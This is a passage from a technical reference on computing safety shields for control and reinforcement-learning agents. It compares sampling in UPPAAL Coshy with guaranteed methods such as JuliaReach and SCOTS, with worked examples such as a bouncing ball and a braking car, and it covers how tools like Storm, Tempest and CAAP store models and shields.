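Twenty repetitions therefore reduce the probability of missing the danger from 39% to about 6 in a billion. But if the dangerous outcome has a probability of only 0.001, 180 simulations still have an 84% chance of missing it. A user who knows of a rare but serious event, such as a sensor failure, cannot rely on Coshy's simulations to include it.

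The 2023 prototype avoided this problem by treating random quantities as extra dimensions to sample, or by always using their worst value. For the ball, it assumed the greatest possible loss of speed at every bounce. Someone had to write the sampling code for each model by hand. *Uppaal Coshy* explains that finding the sources of randomness automatically was difficult because UPPAAL's language allows so many kinds of model. Coshy therefore lets the simulator draw random values, which also permits distributions that have no upper limit and therefore no worst value.

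Rounding to cells may offset some of the missed transitions, because a point that Coshy never simulated often leads to a cell that another point has already found. Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated one action from each and checked whether the prototype had recorded the resulting transitions. With n = 3 and cells at most 1 wide, it had recorded more than 99% of them. A missed transition matters only if it leads to an unsafe cell when all the recorded ones lead to safe cells.

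Brorholt tested how the number of points per cell affects the finished shield by computing it once with 16 points and once with 256. The two versions differed in 88 of 520,000 cells, and the one with more points was stricter. An agent that repeats the same motion thousands of times may still visit one of those 88 cells often.

### Sampling compared with a guaranteed method

Brorholt and colleagues also computed the ball's shield with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all reachable states in a slightly larger set. The result may include transitions that the system does not have, but it never omits a real one. A shield built from it is therefore safe by construction, as long as the model is right.

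With cells 0.01 wide, the grid had 3.6 million cells. JuliaReach took 41 hours, while sampling with n = 4 took 19 minutes. The two shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. This agreement is good evidence that sampling missed little of importance on this grid, because the comparison was made cell by cell and does not depend on which states an agent visits.

JuliaReach was also more sensitive to its settings. It divides the 0.1 seconds between decisions into time steps, and the successful run used 100 of them. With 50 steps it still took more than 24 hours, and the larger sets it computed made the starting state appear unsafe, so the result was useless as a shield. It also failed to find a safe strategy on a grid with cells 0.02 wide.

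The ball is a fairly easy case for JuliaReach because its equations are linear between bounces. For nonlinear systems, the gap in running time may be larger. But a tool computes a shield only once, so a user who needs a proof for a small system may find 41 hours acceptable.

### When more samples remove the shield

To test the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million episodes. They used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would then hardly test the shield. The table shows some of their results. "Start unsafe" means that the shield allows no action in the starting state.

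| System | Cell width | n | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.02 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Ball | 0.02 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| Ball | 0.01 | 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 0.05 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 0.05 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | start unsafe |
| Converter | 0.02 | 3 | 8 min 59 s | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | start unsafe |
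| Oil pump | 0.1 | 2 | 32 min 15 s | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 4 | 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run |

The first row shows that sampling can produce an unsafe shield. With two points per dimension, the prototype simulated only the corners of each cell, and the resulting shield let the ball stop. Using four points per dimension took 24 seconds longer, and the test then found no violation. Smaller cells also removed the problem but took much more computation.

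The converter is an industrial circuit that raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of the target. With cells 0.05 wide and n = 2, the prototype returned a shield that passed the test. With n = 3, it found no shield, because the extra points revealed transitions that the coarser sample had missed, and including them meant the controller could no longer win the game from the initial state.

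Safe control of the converter may still be possible, since a shield existed for n = 2, 3 and 4 on the grid with a width of 0.02. Cells of width 0.05 probably add too much imaginary behaviour, as in the random walk, and the sample with n = 2 probably happened to leave out enough of it for a shield to exist. That shield may have been good in practice, but it depended on incomplete sampling. A user should therefore raise n until the shield stops changing, and make the cells smaller if the shield disappears.

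Both remedies require a lot of computation when there are many variables. Doubling n multiplies the number of simulations by 2ᵏ, and halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by the same factor. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 increased the computing time tenfold for the oil pump, which has the most dimensions of these systems. The pump must keep the amount of oil in a tank between two limits while a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations.

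For cruise control, a grid with cells 1 wide made the initial state unsafe for n = 2. With cells 0.5 wide, the prototype found shields in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on n, and none failed the test.

### Coshy's results and what a test can show

*Uppaal Coshy* reports these times for the finished tool:

| System | n | m | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 s |
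| Converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 s |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 s |
| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 s |

The converter took more than six times as long as the ball, although its grid has fewer than a tenth as many cells. Actions in the converter and the random walk have very uncertain outcomes, so both needed 20 runs per point. The water tank is deterministic, so one run per point is enough.

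Each shield went through 10,000 simulated runs without a violation. At a confidence level of 99%, this puts the probability of an unsafe run between 0 and 0.00053, so at least 99.947% of runs are safe. (The paper's summary of its results gives 99.47%, apparently a misprint, since the interval it reports for the ball ends at 0.00053.)

Each run of the ball lasts 120 seconds. If one run in 1,900 were unsafe, which is about the highest rate the test allows, a player who never stopped would lose the ball about once every 63 hours. To lower that limit to one unsafe run in a million, the user would need about 5.3 million runs without a violation.

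The result also applies only to the strategy in the test. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour and may reach states that the tested strategy never visits. The reward can even lead it towards a cell that the shield wrongly allows, for example if letting the ball drop a little lower saves a hit. Shields from Tiga and JuliaReach don't have this weakness, since their guarantees cover every agent that keeps to the allowed actions. The test also uses the same UPPAAL model as the synthesis, so it cannot reveal that the real ball loses more speed than the model assumes.

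### Energy instead of height

The ball needs a fine grid because its motion cuts across the cells. In the example above, one cell led to four others after a single step of free flight. The environment can choose the cell with the least height and speed after each step, so the ball can lose energy in flight in the game, although it loses none in reality. With coarse cells, these false losses are enough to stop the ball.

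Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, solve this problem by changing the coordinates. In place of height they use the ball's mechanical energy, which for a mass of 1 kilogram is

E = 9.81 · p + ½ · v².

A ball at rest at 5 metres has an energy of 49.05. After falling for 0.1 seconds, it is at 4.951 metres with a velocity of −0.981, and its energy is still 49.05. On a grid of energy and velocity, the ball stays in the same energy interval until it bounces or the player hits it, so the grid can use much larger cells.

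Velocity has to remain as the second coordinate. Energy and height together would determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and a grid based on them marked every cell as unsafe. With energy and velocity, the height follows from

p = (E − ½ · v²) / 9.81.

The simulator still works with height. For each sample point, the program converts energy to height, simulates the ball until the next decision and converts the new height back to energy. In Coshy, the user adds these two conversions to the model as functions that run just after the player's choice and just before the next one. The grid in the query becomes

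```
{ e[0, 100]:25, v[-13, 13]:26, Ball.location }
```

It has 25 × 26 × 2 = 1,300 cells, about a thousandth of the original number. Coshy computed the shield in 5 seconds instead of 218.

The safety proof still holds after the change of coordinates, so if the transitions are exact, a shield for the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones. Sampling errors remain, however, and larger cells leave wider gaps between the sample points. With n = 3, neighbouring points are now 0.5 m/s apart instead of 0.01 m/s, so a user who enlarges the cells has good reason to raise n as well.

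The method works best when some quantity stays constant between the agent's actions. An orbiting satellite, for example, stays at the same distance from the centre unless it steers in or out. For a satellite that had to avoid several obstacles, Brorholt and colleagues replaced the usual two coordinates with angle and distance. This reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. The new shield was also more accurate around the central obstacle, where the old one had blocked a large safe area.

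They knew of no such quantity for a pole balanced on a moving cart, so they constructed a coordinate by experiment. On a 20 × 20 grid, the full computation marked every cell unsafe, but the rough outline of the safe region was still visible after three rounds. They fitted a curve through the middle of this region and used the distance from it as the new coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller gain than for the ball.

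## SCOTS: shields from differential equations with guaranteed bounds

SCOTS simulates only the centre of each grid cell and widens the result to cover every other point in the cell. It calculates how much to widen from a mathematical bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate, so its finite model includes everything the real system can do. Coshy simulates more points in each cell but can miss a dangerous one between them. However, SCOTS requires the user to write the system as a differential equation and supply the bound.

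In *SCOTS* (2016), Rungger and Zamani presented the tool as a way to compute "symbolic controllers", which is what control engineers call controllers derived from a finite model. The tool's page at the Technical University of Munich (TUM's *SCOTS*) describes it as a baseline version of one of the most basic methods in the field and says other researchers are welcome to extend it. Rungger wrote the manual for version 0.2, *SCOTS (0.2)* (2017).

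### The user's program

SCOTS has no modelling language. The user writes a C++ program that includes the tool's files, and running this program computes the controller. The system must have the form

x′ = f(x, u) + w(t),

where x is the state, u the input and w(t) a disturbance. The user gives a limit on the size of the disturbance for each variable, and within these limits it may vary in any way. The controller picks a new input every τ seconds and holds it constant in between.

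A continuous version of the braking car has distance d and speed v, with

d′ = −v and v′ = u + w, where w is at most 0.1 in either direction.

In this equation, a braking car does not stop at speed 0, so u here is the push of a motor that can also drive the car backwards. A rule that switches the brakes off at standstill would make f discontinuous, but the standard formula for SCOTS's margin requires f to be smooth in the state. For the same reason, the bouncing ball does not fit this form.

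In version 0.2, the main parts of the car's program look like this:

```
const double tau = 0.5;                     // sampling time
using state_type = std::array<double,2>;    // distance, speed
using input_type = std::array<double,1>;    // acceleration

auto car_post = [](state_type &x, const input_type &u) {
  auto rhs = [](state_type &dx, const state_type &x,
                const input_type &u) {
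    dx[0] = -x[1];
    dx[1] = u[0];
  };
  scots::runge_kutta_fixed4(rhs, x, u, 2, tau, 10);
};

auto radius_post = [](state_type &r, const state_type &,
                      const input_type &u) {
  auto rhs = [](state_type &dr, const state_type &r,
                const input_type &) {
    dr[0] = r[1];
    dr[1] = 0.1;
  };
  scots::runge_kutta_fixed4(rhs, r, u, 2, tau, 10);
};

state_type s_lb={{0.2,-2}}, s_ub={{20,4}}, s_eta={{0.2,0.2}};
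input_type i_lb={{-2}}, i_ub={{2}}, i_eta={{1}};
scots::UniformGrid ss(2, s_lb, s_ub, s_eta);
scots::UniformGrid is(1, i_lb, i_ub, i_eta);

scots::TransitionFunction tf;
scots::Abstraction<state_type,input_type> abs(ss, is);
abs.compute_gb(tf, car_post, radius_post);

auto safe = [](const scots::abs_type &) { return true; };
auto win = scots::solve_invariance_game(tf, safe);
```

The function "car_post" computes where the car is after half a second without disturbance, and "radius_post" computes the margin. The next lines define the grids. Cell centres lie 0.2 apart, at distances from 0.2 to 20 and speeds from −2 to 4, which makes 100 × 31 = 3,100 cells. The agent can choose from five accelerations, −2 to 2 in steps of 1.

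The function "safe" declares every cell safe. This works because SCOTS disables any input in a cell that could take the car off the grid. The lowest cells begin at a distance of 0.1, so a car that stays on the grid never reaches the obstacle. The same restriction applies at the other edges of the grid, so a car 20 metres away may not back off any further.

### From the centre of a cell to a box

The margin is called a growth bound. Suppose two runs of the system use the same input u, one with disturbances and one without, and start at most r apart. The growth bound β(r, u) limits how far apart they can be after τ seconds, with a separate limit for each variable.

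Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give a formula for it. The user first finds a matrix L that limits how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of the others. The entry in row i and column j must be at least as large as the partial derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ, taken as an absolute value unless i = j. The growth bound is then the solution after τ seconds of

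r′ = L · r + w,

where r starts at half the width of a cell and w now stands for the limits on the disturbance.

For the car, the only entry in L that is not zero is a 1, because speed changes distance. The half-widths therefore follow

r_d′ = r_v and r_v′ = 0.1.

Both start at 0.1. After half a second they are

r_v = 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.15

r_d = 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.5 + ½ · 0.1 · 0.5² = 0.1625.

The first term in each line is the size of the cell. The second term for distance comes from not knowing the speed exactly, and the rest comes from the disturbance.

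A diagonal entry of L may be negative, which makes the box grow more slowly or even shrink. If air resistance changed the car's equation to v′ = u − v + w, differences in speed would shrink as fast as the disturbance increased them, so r_v would stay at 0.1.

To find the successors of a cell, SCOTS simulates its centre, draws a box with these half-widths around the end point and records every cell that the box touches. Take the cell at distance 5 and speed 2 with acceleration −2. The centre moves to

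d = 5 − 2 · 0.5 + ½ · 2 · 0.5² = 4.25 and v = 2 − 2 · 0.5 = 1.

The box spans distances from 4.0875 to 4.4125 and speeds from 0.85 to 1.15. It touches nine cells, with centres at distances 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 and speeds 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

The car cannot reach one of these nine cells, the one at distance 4.0 and speed 0.8. To end that close, it would have to start faster than the speed at the centre of its starting cell, and then it would end too fast for this cell. The true set of end points is a slanted shape inside the box, so the box also includes corners that the car cannot reach. This makes the shield stricter but never unsafe. Reissig and colleagues point out that splitting a cell into smaller boxes for this calculation alone can remove some of these corners without changing the grid.

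Close to the obstacle, an input remains available only if the whole box stays on the grid. In the cell at distance 0.6 and speed 1, an acceleration of −1 moves the centre of the box to 0.225. Its lower edge is then at 0.0625, outside the grid, so SCOTS disables this input. With an acceleration of −2, the centre ends at 0.35 and the lower edge at 0.1875, which is still on the grid.

### Why knowing the cell is enough

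Reissig and colleagues call the link between the real system and the finite model a feedback refinement relation. Let F(x, u) be the set of states that the real system can reach from state x in one sampling period with input u, and G(c, u) the set of cells that the finite model lists as successors of cell c. The relation pairs states with cells, and for every pair (x, c) two conditions must hold:

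1. Every input available in c is also available in x.
2. For each of these inputs u, G(c, u) contains every cell paired with any state in F(x, u).

SCOTS pairs each state with every cell that contains it. Condition 2 then holds because the box covers all possible end points and SCOTS records every cell the box touches.

The safety proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the car is in a cell of the winning region and the agent picks an allowed input. The real car then moves to a state whose cell, by condition 2, is listed as a successor in the finite model. All listed successors of an allowed input are in the winning region, so the car stays in the winning region and the same argument applies to the next step. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states the result for controllers that offer a set of inputs, as a shield does. The safe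 inputs for a real state are those stored for its cell.

Older methods used weaker relations, which required only that some cell paired with the next state be a listed successor and let the real system use a different input from the finite model. As a result, a controller for the real system needed to know the exact state and had to carry the whole finite model, which can have billions of transitions, to keep track of which cell counted. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse of their safety result, that the two conditions are necessary if every controller for the finite model is to work on the real system with only the cell as input.

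The word "every" in condition 2 also makes it easy to allow for sensor errors. If the sensors can be wrong by up to z, SCOTS starts from a cell enlarged by z on all sides, computes the growth bound for that cell, and enlarges the resulting box by z again. For the car, errors of up to 0.02 in both readings increase the box's half-widths from 0.1625 to 0.2125 in distance and from 0.15 to 0.19 in speed.

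### Two kinds of fixed point

SCOTS solves two kinds of problem. In an invariance problem, the system must stay in a safe set Z for ever, which is the safety game from the beginning of this reference. In a reachability problem, the system must arrive in a target set Z at some point. Let pre(Y) be the cells that have an input whose every successor lies in Y. Rungger and Zamani compute

the largest Y with Y = Z ∩ pre(Y) for invariance

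the smallest Y with Y = Z ∪ pre(Y) for reachability.

The first is the usual computation of the winning region. The second starts with the target and repeatedly adds cells from which the controller can force a move into the current set.

To solve the invariance problem, version 0.2 starts with all pairs of a safe cell and an available input, and puts the unsafe cells and those without any available input in a queue. For each cell in the queue, it deletes the pairs that might lead there and adds any cell that loses its last input to the queue. It therefore doesn't recompute the whole set in every round.

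The pairs that remain at the end form the most permissive strategy, so an invariance controller from SCOTS can serve as a shield. The function "get_control" takes a measured state, finds its cell and returns the list of safe inputs.

A reachability controller is unsuitable as a shield. SCOTS 0.2 stores only one input per cell, the one that reaches the target in the fewest steps in the worst case. The 2016 version kept more, but only inputs that brought the system closer to the target, so an agent confined to them could do little except move toward it.

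SCOTS provides no fallback for states outside the winning region. The formal definition of the controller permits every input there, because the guarantee has already failed. In version 0.2 the user gets an error message instead.

### Coarse cells and empty shields

Suppose the car has to wait in front of a charging post and stay between 0.9 and 1.3 metres from it. With cells 0.2 metres wide, this band contains two cells, centred at 1.0 and 1.2. After each step the box is 0.325 metres wide, so it fits into the band only if its centre lies between 1.0625 and 1.1375. The car must therefore move at least 0.0625 metres away from the post when it is in the nearer cell, and at least that far towards the post when it is in the farther cell. Every box that fits touches both cells, so the environment can always pick the cell that forces the car to reverse direction.

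To cover 0.0625 metres in half a second, the car needs an average velocity of 0.125 m/s. Under constant acceleration, this is the mean of the velocities at the start and end of the step. A car that is backing away at speed s and has to approach must therefore end the step approaching at s + 0.25 m/s or more. The environment then forces the car to change direction again, and the speed rises by at least 0.25 m/s each time until it exceeds the limit of the grid. The computation therefore removes every cell, which leaves the shield empty.

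Once the real car is in the middle of the band, a controller that reads the exact distance and speed can keep it within 3 centimetres of that point at every sampling instant. The finite model fails, as in the random walk, because it records only the cell. With half-widths of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the box is 0.055 wide and a shield exists, provided the accelerations also come in small enough steps. The grid then has a hundred times as many cells.

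A loose growth bound, like coarse cells, can make a control problem unsolvable on the finite model. Reissig and colleagues found a controller that steered a vehicle through a maze. Their growth bound depended on the input, because the uncertainty grows faster at high speed, and the finite model had 37.3 million transitions. When they used the worst bound over all inputs for every input, the model grew to 43.3 million transitions and the problem had no solution.

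An empty result can therefore mean that the task is impossible, the grid is too coarse or the bound is too loose. The readme of a fork of *SCOTS* recommends a first run with the margin set to 0, so that each input leads to a single point. If even this run finds no controller, a correct growth bound will not help. A controller found this way has no guarantee, and the user still has to derive the real bound.

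### What the guarantee leaves out

SCOTS checks the requirement only at the sampling instants, so its guarantee does not cover the time between them. The same limitation applies to the discrete cruise-control model.

Reissig and colleagues allow for this by tightening the requirement, so that a system which satisfies the stricter version at the sampling instants satisfies the original one at all times. SCOTS does not do this automatically. For the car, the total acceleration is never more than 2.1, and the distance between two instants can fall below the smaller of the two end values by at most

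2.1 · 0.5² / 8 ≈ 0.066.

The shield computed on the grid above keeps the car at least 0.1 metres away at every sampling instant, which also prevents crashes between instants. To guarantee this for a nonlinear system, the user would need a tool that encloses every state the system might reach during the sampling period. The growth bound requires such an enclosure anyway, because the matrix L has to be valid throughout it. Rungger computes the enclosure with the solver VNODE-LP, which uses interval arithmetic to account for its own rounding errors.

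Rungger warns that SCOTS itself does not use validated numerics, so simulation and rounding errors can affect the result even though the underlying theorem is exact. To test the effect, Rungger computed the finite model of a landing aircraft with two solvers and five settings in total. All five runs gave the same 5.86 billion transitions. This is good evidence that numerical errors changed nothing there, though a system with sharper dynamics might be more sensitive. JuliaReach, which Brorholt and colleagues used for the ball, is the safer choice for a user who needs a strict proof.

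User mistakes are probably a greater danger, because SCOTS cannot check whether a growth bound is correct. If the car's "radius_post" left out the line for the disturbance, SCOTS would still run and return a larger, unsafe winning region. The guarantee also covers only the inputs in the grid, each held for a full sampling period.

### Sizes and running times

Rungger and Zamani tested SCOTS on two examples. In the first, a vehicle has to cross a maze of 10 by 10 units without touching the walls. The vehicle has three state variables, two for position and one for direction, and two inputs, speed and steering. Rungger and Zamani compared SCOTS with Pessoa, an older tool of the same kind, and with an unreleased program from the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich.

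| Program | Transitions | Time for the finite model | Time for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessoa | 34.0 million | 13,509 s | 535 s |
| SCOTS, walls in the grid | 37.3 million | 100 s | 413 s |
| SCOTS, walls removed from the grid | 19.0 million | 53 s | 210 s |
| Unreleased program | 28.4 million | 2.33 s | 0.22 s |

Pessoa's times were measured on an older and slower processor, which according to Rungger and Zamani explains the difference in the last column. They say Pessoa was slow to construct the model because parts of it are written in Matlab. The unreleased program constructed the model more than 20 times faster than SCOTS, and the controller about 1,000 times faster. One reason is that the 2016 version of SCOTS stored everything in decision diagrams, which save memory but take time to update. The other is that the unreleased program used a better reachability algorithm, of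 a type that SCOTS 0.2 also has.

The second example is closer to shielding because it is an invariance problem. An electrical converter has to keep a current between 1.15 and 1.55 and a voltage between 5.45 and 5.85 by opening and closing a switch. The position of the switch is the input, so the equation is smooth for each input. SCOTS took 18.1 seconds to build the finite model and 75.4 seconds to compute the controller. Pessoa's most similar method took 934.4 and 91.1 seconds. CoSyMA, a third tool, took 8.32 seconds to compute the controller, but it works only for systems whose trajectories converge. In the manual's version, the grid points are 0.0005 apart, which gives about 640,000 cells.

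The aircraft is the manual's largest example. It has three state variables (speed, flight path angle and altitude), about 8 million cells and 20 inputs. Building the model took between 233 and 1,036 seconds, depending on the solver, and the example requires 32 gigabytes of memory.

Reissig and colleagues expect the effort to grow rapidly with the number of state variables, as it does for all grid-based methods. With 100 cells per variable, four variables give 100 million cells and five give 10 billion. By default, SCOTS 0.2 uses 32-bit cell numbers, which limit it to about 4.3 billion cells.

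### SCOTS and learning agents

No well-known published experiment seems to have used SCOTS to shield a learning agent, although a small one may exist. There are therefore no figures for how such a shield affects an agent's rewards or how often it would have to intervene. The nearest published work is the sampling-based shielding by Brorholt and colleagues.

Controllers from SCOTS run on real machines. TUM's *Case Studies* describes one that makes a small mobile robot, the Khepera IV, reach certain places or visit them repeatedly. The robot follows a finished controller and does not learn.

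The size of the finite model may be one reason for the lack of experiments. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that finite abstractions of continuous systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. Its method describes the safe states with formulas instead of a grid. The objection is strong for a robot arm with a dozen state variables but weaker for systems like the converter, where SCOTS finished in a minute and a half on an ordinary processor.

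Other tools remove some of SCOTS's limits. Mascot, short for "Multi-layered Adaptive SCOTS", extends SCOTS's code and also handles safety requirements. It uses several grids, from coarse to fine, and explores the finer ones only where needed. MPI-SWS's *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis* reports that Mascot was five times faster than SCOTS on a standard example. The task in that example was to reach a target, so the speedup for a shield could differ.

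SCOTS's built-in requirements refer only to sets of states. For a rule with memory, like the one for the hot-water tank's valve, the user has to extend the model. SCOTS can pass its finite model to another program, slugs, for some richer requirements. According to ROCS's *User Guide*, ROCS directly accepts formulas in linear temporal logic that translate into deterministic Büchi automata. These formulas can express safety rules with memory, as well as tasks such as patrolling between two places for ever. These tasks have no most permissive strategy, because an agent may postpone its next visit any number of times but not for ever.

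SCOTS solves a worst-case game, so it ignores how likely a disturbance is and cannot handle unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise. AMYTISS handles random noise in discrete-time systems by building an MDP from the equations instead of a game. It computes the probability of staying safe for a given number of steps, the kind of value Tempest compares with a threshold.

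## How the tools store models and shields

A shield synthesis tool has to hold all the transitions in memory while it solves the game, but it does this only once, usually on a large computer. The finished shield stores only the allowed actions for each state, but it has to stay with the agent, possibly on a small chip inside a robot. SCOTS's model of the landing aircraft has 5.86 billion transitions, while a table of allowed inputs would need at most one entry for each of its 8 million cells.

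### Listing every transition

An explicit-state tool numbers the states and lists the transitions of each one. Storm keeps this list as a matrix, with one row for every action in every state and one column for every possible next state. The braking car has 33 combinations of distance and speed if one includes the crashes. Three rows belong to the car at distance 5 with speed 1:

| Action | Next states and their probabilities |
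|---|---|
| brake | distance 5, speed 0: 1 |
| keep | distance 4, speed 1: 0.9; distance 3, speed 1: 0.1 |
| accelerate | distance 3, speed 2: 0.9; distance 2, speed 2: 0.1 |

Written in full, these rows would contain 99 numbers, 94 of them zero. A sparse matrix stores only the five nonzero values and their column numbers.

A matrix entry typically takes 16 bytes, 8 for the column and 8 for the probability, so memory grows in proportion to the number of transitions. Five robots on a floor with 100 squares give 10 billion states. Even with a single transition per state, the matrix would fill 160 gigabytes.

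### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states without listing them. It treats each state as a string of bits and tests the bits one after another until it is clear whether the state is in the set.

For example, the car at speed 2 is safe at distances of 3 or more. On a road of 1,023 squares, the distance takes ten bits. If any of the eight highest bits is 1, the distance is at least 4 and the car is safe. Otherwise, the car is safe only if both remaining bits are 1. The diagram needs ten tests, one per bit, to represent 1,021 safe distances. A road a thousand times longer would need ten more tests.

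A diagram saves memory when the set it stores has a regular pattern, because the program stores identical parts of the diagram once and points to that copy wherever it is needed. A set with no pattern has no identical parts to share, so its diagram can take more memory than a plain list.

The size of the diagram also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose the unsafe states are those in which two robots stand on the same square of a floor with 1,024 squares. If the diagram compares the two positions bit by bit, it needs 30 tests. If it tests the whole position of the first robot before that of the second, it needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 squares, and 3,069 tests in total. Finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, so programs rely on rules of thumb.

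A multi-terminal decision diagram ends in numbers instead of yes or no, so it can hold probabilities. For a machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step and then stays broken, the diagram first tests whether the machine works now and then whether it works at the next step. Its four paths end in 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 1, which are the four entries of the transition matrix, so the diagram is no smaller than the matrix here.

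Consider a model with 20 sensors, each of which fails with probability 0.1 at every step, regardless of its previous state. The transition matrix has about a million rows, each with about a million non-zero entries. The probability of an outcome depends only on how many sensors fail, so a decision diagram can store all of these entries with 210 tests and 21 end values. But if each sensor has its own failure probability, the outcomes can all have different probabilities, and the diagram then needs over a million end values.

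Value iteration has the same difficulty. A model may contain only a few distinct probabilities, but the risks computed from them can differ in every state. The diagram for the risks may then be larger than the one for the model.

### Storm's engines

Storm supports both formats, and the user picks one by choosing an "engine":

| Engine | Builds the model as | Computes the probabilities on |
|---|---|---|
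| sparse (the default) | a sparse matrix | the same matrix |
| dd | decision diagrams | decision diagrams |
| hybrid | decision diagrams | a sparse matrix of the undecided states |
| dd-to-sparse | decision diagrams | a sparse matrix of the whole model |

The hybrid engine uses diagrams to find the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, since this depends only on which transitions exist. It then converts the remaining states to a matrix for the arithmetic. This avoids the risks of doing the arithmetic on diagrams, but the matrix must still fit in memory.

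Storm gets its decision diagrams from one of two libraries, CUDD or Sylvan. CUDD is older, and SCOTS also uses it. Sylvan can spread work over several processor cores and store exact fractions. Storm has its own code for sparse matrices and can pass systems of linear equations to the libraries Eigen and gmm++.

### Tempest's explicit-state limit

Tempest inherits these engines, but Pranger and Könighofer report that all of its queries for shield synthesis run on explicit-state models, which restricts shielding to small state spaces. They intend to add a version based on symbolic model checking, which uses decision diagrams. Until then, a user may be able to compute the lowest crash probability of a very large MDP with Storm's "dd" engine but be unable to get a shield for it from Tempest.

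Decision diagrams would not necessarily solve the problem, because Tempest's Python interface stores the risk of each action, and these risks may have many different values. It keeps them so that users can try several thresholds without solving the model again. Once a user applies a threshold, each action is either allowed or blocked, which a diagram may store compactly.

The word "symbolic" does not reliably indicate how a tool stores its model. Pranger and Könighofer call a model in the PRISM language "symbolic" because it describes the states with variables and commands, but Tempest expands it into a list of states. In control engineering, a "symbolic model" is any finite model made of cells, however it is stored.

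### Diagrams and tables in SCOTS

SCOTS changed its default format between versions. In the 2016 version, Rungger and Zamani used binary decision diagrams (BDDs) for the finite model, the safe set and the controller, which the program saved in a file ending in ".bdd". Rungger and Zamani planned to try other formats because BDDs were slow to update.

Version 0.2 of SCOTS uses explicit tables by default and needs only a C++ compiler. These tables can use a lot of memory. In the aircraft example, storing one 4-byte cell number per transition would take 23.4 gigabytes, which is consistent with Rungger's statement that the example requires 32 gigabytes.

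BDDs remain available in version 0.2 for users who install CUDD. Rungger recommends them for saving memory, for storing controllers compactly and for passing models to other tools such as slugs. Users also need BDDs to write their own synthesis algorithms. The manual warns that the part of CUDD that saves diagrams to a file contains errors, and lists the lines of code to correct.

### A shield as a table or a tree

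The simplest format for a finished shield is a lookup table with one entry per state or cell. To find an entry on a grid, the program subtracts the grid's lower limit from each variable and divides by the width of a cell. This takes the same short time for a table of any size. However, the tables can be large. Coshy's table for the bouncing ball has 1,430,000 entries, most of which are the same as their neighbours.

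A decision tree replaces the table with a series of questions about the variables. The braking car's shield has 30 entries on a road of ten squares. As a tree it has six questions and seven answers, called leaves:

```
if d < 6:
    if d < 3:
        if v < 1:    brake, keep
        elif v < 2:  brake
        else:        no safe action
    else:
        if v < 1:    brake, keep, accelerate
        elif v < 2:  brake, keep
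        else:        brake
else:
    brake, keep, accelerate
```

The tree compares whole numbers, whereas a BDD tests one bit at a time. The tree can also test different conditions on different branches, and it is easier to read. However, it can't share identical parts, so "brake, keep" appears twice.

### CAAP: merging cells into boxes

The program CAAP, short for "Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings", shrinks Coshy's shields without changing them. It merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger boxes. It starts from one cell and tries to extend it upwards in one variable at a time, in random order. According to *Uppaal Coshy*, each extension has to meet three conditions:

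1. All cells in the box allow the same set of actions.
2. The box does not overlap a finished box.
3. Whatever remains of a region that the box cuts into is still a single box.

When a box cannot be extended along any variable, CAAP keeps it and starts a new box from an uncovered cell. In the braking car's shield, a box that starts at distance 3 and speed 0 can grow to distance 10, because all three actions are safe there. It cannot grow to speed 1, because the shield blocks accelerating at distance 3 and speed 1. CAAP covers the 30 cells with seven boxes.

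A list of boxes is slow to search, so a further step converts it into a decision tree. At each node, the program looks for a test that splits few boxes and puts about half of them on either side. Splitting a box adds a leaf but does not change which actions the shield allows. The user can then run CAAP again on the tree. Most of the reduction comes from the first run, and the size usually stops changing after a few more. The third condition matters only in these later runs, where the regions differ in size. CAAP does not guarantee the smallest possible result.

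*Uppaal Coshy* reports these reductions:

| System | Cells | Boxes | Cells per box | Time for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| Converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

The location Stop makes the ball's figure look better, because half of the cells belong to Stop and a single box can cover them all.

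The saving in bytes is also smaller than the table suggests, because a question in a tree takes more space than an entry in a lookup table. With two actions, a packed lookup table needs 2 bits per cell, or about 358 kilobytes for the ball. If each question takes 12 bytes, a tree with 2,972 leaves needs about 36 kilobytes, a tenth as much. For the water tank, the packed lookup table takes only 42 bytes, and the tree would be larger. *Uppaal Coshy* calls the reduction "crucial for deployment on an embedded device". This is plausible for large grids on chips with little memory, but an ordinary computer could hold any of the four lookup tables.

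The choice of coordinates can matter more than the compression. When the ball's grid uses energy and velocity instead of height and velocity, Coshy needs only 1,300 cells, and CAAP reduces them to 79 boxes. This is probably because the border between safe and unsafe states follows curves of constant energy. In the original coordinates, the boxes need many small steps to approximate these curves.

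CAAP is still separate from UPPAAL, so the user saves the shield to a file, runs CAAP on it and loads the result:

```
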